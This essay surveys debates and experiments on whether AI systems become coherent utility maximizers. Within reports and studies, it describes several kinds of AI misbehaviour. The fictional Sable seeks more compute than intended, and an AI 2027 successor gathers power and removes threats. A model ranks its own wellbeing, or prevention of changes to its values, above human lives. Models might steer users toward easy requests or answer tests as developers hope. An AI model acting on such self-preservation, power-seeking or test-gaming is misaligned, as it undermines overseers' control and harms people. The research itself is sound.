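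*Early stage goal-directednesss* (2025), by the forum writer Raemon, describes how an AI might become more coherent, using the fictional AI Sable from a book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that year. Sable starts with a jumble of trained tendencies, including staying in confinement and trying new strategies when stuck. While working on a hard mathematics problem, it notices that more computing resources would help, and it may try to get more than its owners intended. It doesn't need a unified goal to do this. Later, with more resources and time to examine itself, it notices that some of its goals conflict and that it keeps losing out by leaving the conflicts unresolved. It then resolves them in a way that depends on its history. Raemon compares Sable to a person who wants to eat ice cream and also wants to lose weight, and has to choose between them each day.

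A reader questioned whether the outcome would be as unpredictable as this suggests. The reader argued that when people's usual rules of thumb conflict, they fall back on more robust ones, and that training should encourage AI systems to do the same. A system that imitates people will also imitate this. Developers who grade each step of its reasoning will want it to resolve conflicts robustly, and those who grade only results will favor whatever reliably produces a high score. Raemon agreed that researchers can make informed guesses about which drives will emerge, but still expected surprising results from an extremely powerful system. The reader's objection is about how these conflicts will be resolved, not whether they will be. Even if the reader is right, a system that resolves every conflict in favor of a high score could still be dangerous.

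A system that can modify itself can also have a reason to stay inconsistent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that acting like an expected utility maximizer has limited benefits and considerable drawbacks. In one of his examples, a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing its successor. A consistent successor has to lack one of these preferences. Suppose it prefers A to C. It will then pay to get A instead of C, which its designer would see as spending money to make things worse, because the designer prefers C to A. The designer therefore has a reason to leave the cycle in place, whereas Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove every vulnerability.

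### Training

Reinforcement learning makes behavior more frequent when it earns more reward, so it selects for high reward in the situations that come up in training. It selects for consistent preferences over outcomes only if the reward depends on outcomes and inconsistent choices come up often enough to lower the reward.

Some inconsistencies do lower an agent's reward. An agent that keeps turning back and forth between some juice and a friendly adult reaches neither, so training should discourage this dithering. The example comes from shard theory, a proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner that reinforcement builds up many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts. The theory expects these influences to combine into one workable plan at a time, which doesn't require the agent to make the same trade-off between juice and company next week.

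*Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), by the forum writer DragonGod, uses shard theory to argue against expecting maximizers at all. Strong coherence here means a system's decisions approximately maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. The main evidence comes from evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes. Play, friendship and love helped with this, but humans and other mammals seem to value these things for their own sake. DragonGod infers that selection tends to produce many values that depend on context instead of one fixed goal, but calls the argument low-confidence speculation.

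Evolution is only one selection process, so conclusions about animals may not carry over to AI systems. One commenter thought that AI models trained only to predict text are already coherent in a limited sense, because what they do in one context doesn't interfere with what they do in another. Prediction training scores every small step of the output, while reinforcement learning usually gives feedback less often and leaves the model more freedom in how it gets a good score. The commenter therefore expected reinforcement learning to produce narrower and sharper goals.

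Developers can also reward things other than outcomes. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems to obey absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. Since almost any act carries some tiny risk of killing someone, the system estimates how badly it should expect an act to violate its duties, then rounds the estimate so that very small risks count as zero. It uses expected value to break ties.

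Such a system violates the independence axiom. Barrington's example is Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, and exactly one chamber is loaded.

| Ronnie's choice | The loaded chamber is next (1%) | An empty chamber is next (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a small fright |
| Don't pull it | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

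If Ronnie knew that the loaded chamber was next, he would refuse to shoot because his duty would forbid it. If he knew that an empty one was next, he would also refuse, because he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But he doesn't know which is next, and suppose that a 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero. If 1,000 other people are in danger, not shooting leads to an average of 10 deaths and shooting to an average of 0.01, so he shoots. A maximizer of expected value could not choose an act under uncertainty that it would refuse in every possible case.

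Barrington describes two ways to train a system like this. In one, developers punish it for taking too great a risk, even when things turn out well. If it prescribed a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, they would punish it even if the patient survived and the headache went away. In the other, one part of the system proposes acts and a second part vetoes those that carry too much risk. Neither method gives more reward to a system that drops its duties to maximize value, so Barrington concludes that this training doesn't push the system to become a maximizer. A critic might call the system irrational for passing up better outcomes, but by its own standards the quality of an act doesn't depend only on the outcome.

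This is a good counterexample to the idea that training must produce consistency over outcomes, but it doesn't show that the pressure to get results goes away. The part that proposes acts still maximizes reward within the limits of the veto, and Barrington expects an absolutist system to look for loopholes in its duties. The training also poses technical problems that ordinary training doesn't, so developers would have to decide that the added safety was worth the extra work.

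Tan and colleagues point out that whether a system trained on many separate tasks will have goals beyond the current one depends on how it combines rewards. Suppose an assistant can earn 10 points on an easy request and 4 on a hard one. If its goal is to score well on the current request, it will do its best on each. If its goal is a high total over all requests, it has a reason to persuade users to ask for easy things. Testing one request at a time might not distinguish the two assistants, since they might do equally well on any single request. To avoid this, Tan and colleagues suggest designing the system so that it doesn't rank futures containing different sequences of requests, which is another use for incomplete preferences.

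### Commercial and military competition

Competition selects for whatever helps a company, an army or an AI system to outlast its rivals. Inconsistency can be a handicap, but Bales argues it is often a small one. A money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. If an AI has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

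Satisfying the axioms also gives less protection than it seems to. Employers exploit workers through economic power, fraudsters use false information, and professional investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. All these methods work even on a perfect expected utility maximizer. Developers with limited time might therefore do better to improve an AI's knowledge of the stock market than to check its preferences for cycles. A system could also learn a simple trick that protects it from the one money pump it keeps encountering, which would weaken the pressure to make its preferences more coherent in general.

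Successful organizations are often inconsistent. Suppose a company's board has three members who vote on plans X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z > X > Y, Bob X > Y > Z, and Carol Y > Z > X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Its preferences run in a circle even though each member's are consistent. Companies in ruthless markets still use majority votes, and democracies survive in military and economic competition although their policies change with each government. Bales infers that the losses from inconsistency are small or that these arrangements have benefits that outweigh them. He admits that this evidence is far from decisive.

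Tan and colleagues cite economic research by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory, because rival traders compete away the profits from exploiting them. They also cite von Widekind's result that evolution can sustain such preferences. These results don't cover every kind of competition, but they contradict the idea that markets or evolution always eliminate inconsistent agents.

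Full consistency can also require too much computation. Suppose an agent faces 60 yes-or-no decisions. If the value of each doesn't depend on the others, the agent can make them one at a time. If any decision can affect the value of any other, there are 2^60 combinations, which is more than a billion billion, and the agent may have no shortcut for finding the best one. Tan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Camara that an agent can satisfy the axioms in a reasonable amount of time for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. An agent with a utility function of the second kind has to either maximize it only approximately or satisfy the axioms by giving up on coming close to what it originally wanted.

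Limits on computation don't refute the coherence argument, because Yudkowsky had already conceded that perfect coherence usually takes too much of it. An agent can still maximize expected utility approximately, over a coarser description of the world, or only in the situations it meets most often. Bales accepts that developers' efforts to make AI more capable will probably push it somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility, particularly where other agents could realistically exploit it. But he thinks it is unlikely to get all the way there, because of the resources that would take.

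Competition probably puts the most pressure on how a system handles resources. Grace suggests that it would favor systems that consistently value whatever helps them survive, even if they have no other preferences. A firm that wastes money has less to invest, whatever its owners want the money for. This kind of consistency is much narrower than the kind the theorems describe, but it concerns the resources that AI systems would seek according to step 4.

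### Whether conflicting drives become one goal

Forum debates since 2025 have mostly been about AI systems that start with several conflicting drives. One writer doubted that training for capability would produce coherence, because people pursue the two in different ways. They might earn money, take courses or befriend powerful people to become more effective, but go on a long walk to reflect or take psychedelic mushrooms to resolve inner conflicts. People who devote their lives to resolving these conflicts may accomplish little else. The writer also thought that any mind shaped by learning, human or artificial, ends up with a tangle of habits that it can't easily inspect.

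Several people replied that long tasks demand coherence. An AI that spends months on a project has to direct thousands of actions toward the same result, and companies are trying hard to build such AI. The writer found this argument more plausible, but noted that it is a claim about how an AI carries out a task. A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers is very coherent for twenty minutes but may be as conflicted as ever afterwards. Similarly, a model may pursue each instruction it receives without wanting to receive more.

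The most direct argument that drives will merge is a thought experiment in which two ferrets operate a person like a robot. One wants to argue on an internet forum and the other wants bagels. If they fight for control, the first may drop a box of 100 bagels to argue for five minutes, and the second may sell the phone, which the first needs, for $10 to buy three bagels. Both would get more of what they want by making a deal, and the robot would then act like a single agent. The person who proposed this argument had made a similar deal with himself by leaving his phone outside the bedroom to avoid scrolling through Twitter at midnight.

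It is less clear that a deal between an agent's drives would give it one utility function for everything. In the discussion of *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the commenter cfoster0 argued that an agent's drives can stop interfering with one another without the agent wanting to become a maximizer in all situations, because becoming one would mean changing itself in ways its present preferences oppose. DragonGod asked people who disagreed whether they would take a pill that turned them into maximizers of one simple utility function.

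How much this matters depends on whether the drives compete for the same resources. If both drives draw on one budget of time and money and none of it is wasted, then some exchange rate between bagels and arguments fits the resulting choices, just as some price per life fits the hospital administrator's purchases. If the drives rarely compete, waste can be avoided without such a rate, so avoiding it doesn't determine the drives' relative importance.

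Critics also questioned whether an AI's ability to improve itself implies that it will have a single goal. One objected that better thinking, better performance and the merging of all drives into one goal are separate things, and that evidence for the first two doesn't establish the third. The other participant argued that if something can happen, some process steers toward it and nothing steers away from it, it will probably happen eventually. The critic replied that a similar argument would predict a safe superintelligence, because that is also possible and people are working toward it.

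An AI with many drives could build a maximizer even if it never turns itself into one. DragonGod doubted that anyone could build one on purpose, since people can create sophisticated AI only by training it, not by designing its goals directly. Another commenter answered that one can always put a mind inside a loop that generates plans, scores them and carries out the best, though he called this inefficient and a very bad idea for most goals.

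An AI could become dangerous before it resolves the conflicts among its drives. One participant pointed to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI with conflicting drives can't decide which of them are its real goals. It postpones the question and builds a successor whose only goal is to keep the world safe for the original AI, which means gathering power and removing threats. Raemon also thinks an AI might pursue power and security before working out what it wants them for. On this view, even drives that conflict in almost every other way could all lead an AI to seek more resources.

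## What measurements of AI models show about coherence

Whatever training and competition ought to do in theory, researchers can check how coherent AI models actually are. They have used the word for at least three properties:

- Preferences that fit a utility function. The model's choices satisfy the four axioms, or come close to it.
- Low random variation. The model does much the same thing each time someone runs it on the same task.
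- Steady pursuit of one aim. Over a long task, or across many situations, the model's actions work toward the same result.

The coherence theorems concern only preferences that fit a utility function. Having such preferences, pursuing a single aim and behaving without random variation are separate properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others. A faulty calculator that always gives the same wrong answer has no random variation, but it has no aim. A chess program that picks at random among equally good moves varies from game to game but still plays to win. A shopper can rank everything in a supermarket without pursuing any single aim. Even a perfect expected utility maximizer may choose at random when two options tie. But it never picks an option it ranks lower, so random variation that includes lower-ranked options counts against a utility function.

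### People's rankings of intelligence and coherence

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned an assumption he saw in the usual case for AI risk, that a machine far more intelligent than people would also be far more coherent. He suspected it would be less coherent, partly because humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and still sabotage their own plans.

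He recruited 14 scientists he knew, who had worked in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, which gave 60 entities in all. Five raters sorted the 60 by intelligence and six others sorted them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. One of the raters had also written a list.

One group rated intelligence and another rated coherence. Among living creatures, among institutions and among AI models, the entities rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent. AI models were also rated far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed greatly. The wording may partly explain the disagreement, because raters were asked both how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior and whether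 the entity undermines itself. A company with twenty unrelated products does badly on the first question even if its divisions don't interfere with one another.

Sohl-Dickstein called the exercise a pilot and listed several ways it could mislead. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, for example, but look less so because people understand fewer of their actions. A more intelligent system could also be more effective despite being less coherent. If effectiveness is roughly capability times the share of it that serves a consistent purpose, a system with 10 units of capability and a 90% share has 9 effective units, while one with 100 units and a 50% share has 50.

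The rankings record what 11 people thought about entities that existed in 2023, so they provide little evidence about machines more capable than any of those. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the trend might reverse if sufficiently intelligent systems examined their own behavior and made it more consistent. He suggested watching for this as a warning sign.

### Systematic and random errors

Sohl-Dickstein was also one of the researchers who later replaced these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran AI models repeatedly on the same questions and split their errors into two parts:

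error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the total variance across all the questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

As a simple example of the calculation, suppose three models each attempt a coding task ten times, and the code from each attempt either passes or fails a single software test.

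| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The most reliable of the three has the highest error-incoherence, because a second attempt would usually fix its mistake. Over many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a model that has just failed a test would pass it on another attempt. A high value doesn't mean that the model behaves erratically overall.

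Hägele and colleagues did this work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and safety questions on topics such as being disconnected. They also trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function.

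Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning on every kind of task, partly because models reason for longer on harder questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared different runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, but about the same accuracy.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they became more random, although this trend was noisy. On the hardest MMLU questions, errors also became more random with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. In the experiment with small models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The researchers interpret this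 to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it over a long series of steps.

In a test with o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced the variance but not the bias, and the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. If bias and variance start out equal, averaging four answers lowers error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

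Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics thought this went well beyond the evidence. A forum post, *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, called the technical definition of incoherence uninteresting and accused the researchers of switching between it and the ordinary meaning of the word. One of the researchers replied in the post's discussion that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. The researcher mentioned two other kinds of coherence that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run are related to one another. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications, and promised a revision. The paper now uses the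 narrower term "error-incoherence", but its conclusion still predicts failures that serve no stable goal.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* sets aside the question of definitions and argues that the experiments can't establish the paper's conclusion, because the results also fit a plausible hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models being tested.

The choice of tasks may be the most serious limitation. Each of the main tasks had a clear target, and Hägele and colleagues believed that the models' training objectives matched what people wanted on them. The usual worry is about objectives that don't match what people want. In those cases, they say, the mismatch would come to dominate the error as more capable models eliminate the other kinds. So even if the paper's trends continue in much more capable systems, such a system might still competently pursue a badly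 specified goal.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence, because systems that optimize a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems that change over time. This argument has the same weakness as treating the proportions in Turner's theorem as a forecast, since developers don't pick systems at random.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

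The hot mess results measure random variation, so they don't show whether a model's preferences fit a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and presented each pair in both orders. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with sizes ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters.

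Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the standard bell curve. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time. The researchers chose the averages and variances that best fit some of the model's choices, then tested them on other choices.

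A good fit isn't guaranteed, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs and the fitted function has only 1,000 numbers to predict the choices between them. Shah's construction doesn't apply, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance, so the same kayak can't count as a new outcome each time it appears.

The fit improved steadily with scale. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, whereas answering by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with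 the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the fitted values were disturbing. Those fitted to GPT-4o's choices equated one life in Japan with about ten in the United States, and ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These are the most favorable results for the claim that capable systems come to resemble expected utility maximizers. They are weaker evidence about completeness, the axiom Thornley disputes. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively a model chose, but an agent that is indifferent between two options also has complete preferences. Some models always answered "A", or always "B", when they had no clear favorite. The researchers counted this as indifference, which made the utilities fit better. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, they would have needed something like the small improvement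 test.

The trend with size is also hard to extrapolate. The smallest models may choose inconsistently because they barely understand the questions. In that case, some of the improvement in consistency comes from better comprehension and could level off once models understand every option.

### Whether the preferences survive changes in the question

Mazeika and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasing and labels, and after long passages of unrelated software text. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. However, none of the changes gave the models a different task.

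In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on questions such as which is more democratic or which has cooler people. For Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing the question significantly changed the choices in 10% of comparisons, and changing the writing task did so in 37%.

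The researchers then fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in the style of *Utility Engineering*. The overall order was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from different contexts. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

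A single utility function can include the context, just as it can include the day of the week. But if a life saved is the same outcome in an essay as in a news article, a system that allocated a hospital budget under both framings would waste money, like the administrator with two clinics. It isn't clear that the models' own preferences shifted, since they may have been guessing what a Reddit user or a teacher would want to read. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least, so greater capability doesn't seem to remove this sensitivity.

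Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the options instead. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variations of each, making a seven-step ladder from least to most desirable. A ladder about personal freedom, for instance, might run from a trivial new liberty to a sweeping one. They then had models choose between each step and the same 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers step 5 to step 4 should pick step 5 over an unrelated statement at least as often as it picks step 4.

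When models saw two steps from the same ladder, they ordered them correctly 97% of the time on average. When they chose between a step and one of the unrelated statements, the rate at which they picked the step often fell as the steps got better. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences of seven had no such dip. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models are below.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
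|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less consistent than Mini in both columns. All three models scored higher when given time to reason, but another model, GLM-4.5, fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Mazeika and colleagues may still be right about the trend across their much wider range of models. Consistency could rise quickly with size until models understand the options, after which it would no longer depend on size.

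The test counts even a drop from 50% to 48% between neighboring steps as a failure, although this falls well short of a cycle that a trader could exploit. Smooth rising curves fitted most of the sequences closely. But a completely flat sequence passes, so a model gets credit when an unrelated statement is so good or so bad that the step makes no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, and its average curve was notably flat.

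### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A utility function that predicts a model's answers might not influence what the model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models things they had said they preferred. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from near the top or near the bottom of that model's ranking.

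A panel of AI judges, who did not see the promises, compared the two versions. If preferences worked as incentives, the version with the preferred outcome should usually have won. It won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, because when they were directly encouraged to make an effort, their version won 76.8% of the time. The sponsor also affected their work, which got worse when the prize would fund something harmful. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition that had no sponsor.

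The utilities may summarize how models answer questions about preferences without describing anything the models try to bring about. Alternatively, developers may have trained models to do good work regardless of who benefits, or the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. Under any of these explanations, a close fit between choices and a utility function isn't enough to predict goal-directed behavior in today's models, which is the gap between steps 3 and 4 of the coherence argument.

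All of these preference studies can detect inconsistency in the models they test, and researchers can repeat them on each new generation. But a model loses nothing by answering inconsistently in these tests, so they give no information about the pressure toward coherence that Grace describes, which depends on losses. A much more capable system might also recognize the questions as a test and give the answers its developers hope for.

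### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how steadily a system pursues an aim without relying on its preferences. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has goals to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does. For a given utility function, the measure reflects how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues that function than that it acts at random. The paper extends the measure to unknown utility functions and gives methods for calculating it in small formal worlds. This puts a number on the idea behind Fernandez's proposal, but the number depends on which goals the researchers consider. The twitching robot, for example, gets a high score if the candidates include a utility function that counts twitches.

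*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a definition of goal-directedness that is easier to compute. The definition depends on whether a trained system's behavior is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. This excludes the function in Shah's proof, which rewards the right action at every step. Xu and Rivera tested the definition in toy environments, so it is unclear how well it would work on a large language model.

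A model can fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't fully use the skill it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these cases by comparing a model's actual performance with the best that its abilities would allow. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. One of the tasks is to build a tower out of blocks. Suppose that building at random gives a height of 20 centimeters, and that a model reaches 50 when its skill at measuring blocks would allow 60. Its goal-directedness is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75.

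This design is useful for studying more capable systems because it separates gains in skill from gains in goal-directedness. But researchers have to identify and measure the relevant skills, which will be difficult for tasks that people can't do themselves. The prompt also supplies the goal, so a high score shows that the model pursues goals people give it, not that it has goals of its own.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral tests with probes, which are simple programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The tests change the agent's environment in controlled ways and give it tasks with several goals, including some that are useful only as means to others. Evidence from inside a model could become more valuable as models become more capable, because behavior alone may not show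 whether a model shares its developers' aims or only acts as though it does.

AI agents in 2026 can work on one task for a long time, try another approach when something fails, and look for whatever they need to finish. This is goal-directed behavior in the ordinary sense, at least while the task lasts. People who find coherence arguments convincing expected capable systems to act like this, but anyone who knew that developers train agents to complete long tasks would have expected it too. The behavior is therefore weak evidence that the theorems explain anything, and we don't need them to predict that the next generation of agents will also pursue the goals people give them. The theorems would matter more for the prediction that a system pursuing one assigned task after another will come to weigh all outcomes on a single scale. These observations don't settle that prediction, because an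 agent could be relentless in every task and still value a life differently from one task to the next.

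## Why informed researchers still give the argument weight

Shah published his objection in 2018, and he says practically everyone who has spent an hour on it accepts it. Some who accept it still consider coherence one of the main reasons to worry about advanced AI. Several researchers explained their positions in June 2022, during a dispute about Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster.

### The 2022 dispute

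The dispute began when Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that readers shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other smart people who have thought about AI risk for a long time. The fifth of his six complaints was that Yudkowsky had treated coherence arguments as forceful.

Garfinkel defined coherence arguments as ones that draw implications from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Yudkowsky had built his 2016 introductory lecture on one, and Garfinkel guessed that the lecture contained the concise arguments Yudkowsky considered his strongest. Garfinkel cited Shah, Ngo and Drexler and wrote that later analysis had found "either no or very limited implications" for how AI systems will behave.

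He called the example disputable, because it counts against Yudkowsky only if the critics are right. He thought they were, but didn't know how many alignment researchers agreed with him. He knew of one prominent researcher whom Shah's critique had convinced, and he had the impression that people rarely made coherence arguments anymore. But any pause was short. Wentworth and Lorell proved their toy theorem in 2024, and forum writers have argued ever since about whether AI will become coherent.

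Oliver Habryka, commenting on Garfinkel's post, called coherence arguments "one of the central valid arguments in favor of AI Risk". He agreed that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't enough to establish a strong case, and that Shah and Ngo had successfully argued against treating it as if it were. But he had spent more than five hours looking into this while debating them, and as far as he could tell, neither Yudkowsky nor anyone else at MIRI had made that mistake. He thought the core of the argument was competitiveness and economic efficiency, though the theorem played some role and Dutch books were "very suggestive" of the argument's real structure.

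Habryka didn't spell out how competition would make AI systems coherent, and Bales's examples of successful but inconsistent organizations give reason to doubt that it would make them completely coherent. Someone at MIRI called Garfinkel's point "completely wrong" and referred him to Grace's essay. But Grace argues only for a push of unknown strength, and if the push is weak, "very limited implications" would describe it fairly.

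Shah then clarified what he had and hadn't argued. He objects to one specific way of using coherence arguments to support AI risk, which could be called the argument from intelligence:

1. The AI is intelligent.
2. It therefore satisfies the coherence arguments better than people do.
3. It therefore looks to people as though it is maximizing a utility function.
4. It therefore pursues instrumental goals, and the result is doom.

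He said this doesn't rule out other ways of using them, and sketched one that could be called the argument from usefulness:

1. Coherence arguments show that achieving things can typically be factored into beliefs about the world and goals.
2. People will build AI systems to achieve things, so the systems will probably work by having separate beliefs and goals.
3. If the goals are bad, the systems will pursue instrumental goals and people will die.

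Shah was more sympathetic to the argument from usefulness, "though not nearly as much as Eliezer appears to be". He agreed with Garfinkel that the 2016 lecture would probably make listeners think of the argument from intelligence. Similar rhetoric had led Shah to believe that argument for a while. But he thought someone who had the argument from usefulness in mind might also give such a lecture, if they compressed the argument and didn't notice that listeners could take it the other way. He wasn't sure this changed the upshot of Garfinkel's post. He mostly wanted fewer people to think he considered utility functions fake.

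Garfinkel added a link to this clarification. When he later listed things he would do differently, he said he would either add more caveats to the example or leave it out, because Shah and Habryka had pointed out a more favorable reading of Yudkowsky that he hadn't considered. He didn't know whether that reading was correct, or whether it would completely undermine his example. So he became less sure that Yudkowsky had made a mistake, but he didn't withdraw his opinion that Shah's critique was strong.

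### Different theorems and different questions

Some of this dispute comes from people having different mathematics in mind. Garfinkel meant the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Habryka thought Dutch books were more relevant, Yudkowsky's essay refers readers to the complete class theorem, and Wentworth was thinking of results about wasted resources. A good objection to the argument as Garfinkel defined it might therefore not apply to the others' arguments.

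But using a different theorem doesn't repair the argument from intelligence, because none of these results shows that an intelligent system will have any particular goal. Habryka and Shah agreed about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem but still disagreed about how much coherence matters.

A better explanation is that people are answering different questions. One is how an agent with goals will behave if it is good at pursuing them, and the other is whether an AI system will have goals in the first place. The coherence theorems bear on the first question. Shah was objecting to people who used them to show that an AI will have goals.

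Researchers' own comments support this explanation well. Shah told Wentworth that the 2018 post wasn't intended for people like him, because its point probably seemed to him too obvious to be worth stating. Shah said he wouldn't have written it if everyone had been like Wentworth. Wentworth still found the post misleading, so two people can agree about what the theorems imply and disagree about whether an essay on them does more good than harm.

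The argument from usefulness starts from a fact about what people will build, so it doesn't try to derive goals from mathematics. Its weak point is the second step, that achieving things can be factored into beliefs and goals. An observer may be able to analyze an AI's success this way even if the AI has no separate beliefs and goals inside it. Suppose one chess program looks ahead at possible positions and scores them with a separate formula. If its programmers reversed the formula, the program would use all its skill to lose. Another program might have no such formula because it learned to copy the moves of strong players. Both can play well, and an observer can describe both as believing certain things about the board and wanting to win.

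The difference matters because a machine built like the program with the formula could be extremely capable and still aim at the wrong thing. The theorems can't show that advanced AI will be built that way, since their conclusions are "as if" claims. Shah and Yudkowsky's remaining disagreement on this point is about how minds that get things done are likely to work internally.

### A deeper theory of effective action

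In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed the difficulty of alignment in a series of written conversations that MIRI published. Yudkowsky treated the way effective minds work as a subject with deep regularities. If such regularities exist, the coherence theorems could be one sign of them, and a gap in any single theorem would do little to weaken the argument.

Ngo suggested that people might build AI systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic, meaning less inclined to act in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky replied that he thinks of the relevant problems as searches for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. Evidence that these problems don't have this structure would contradict his model of the AI that present research is likely to produce. He avoided his usual names for the structure because he thought they had confused people, but it closely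 resembles expected utility maximization, which also involves options, predictions about their results, and a score.

Yudkowsky compared the problem of building an AI that can do difficult science but can't take over the world to that of building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Developers might train the system only on red cars, but the two tasks have so much in common that any method good enough to find a way of driving red cars will also have found most of what is needed to drive blue ones. He thinks that doing difficult science and taking over the world overlap in a similar way.

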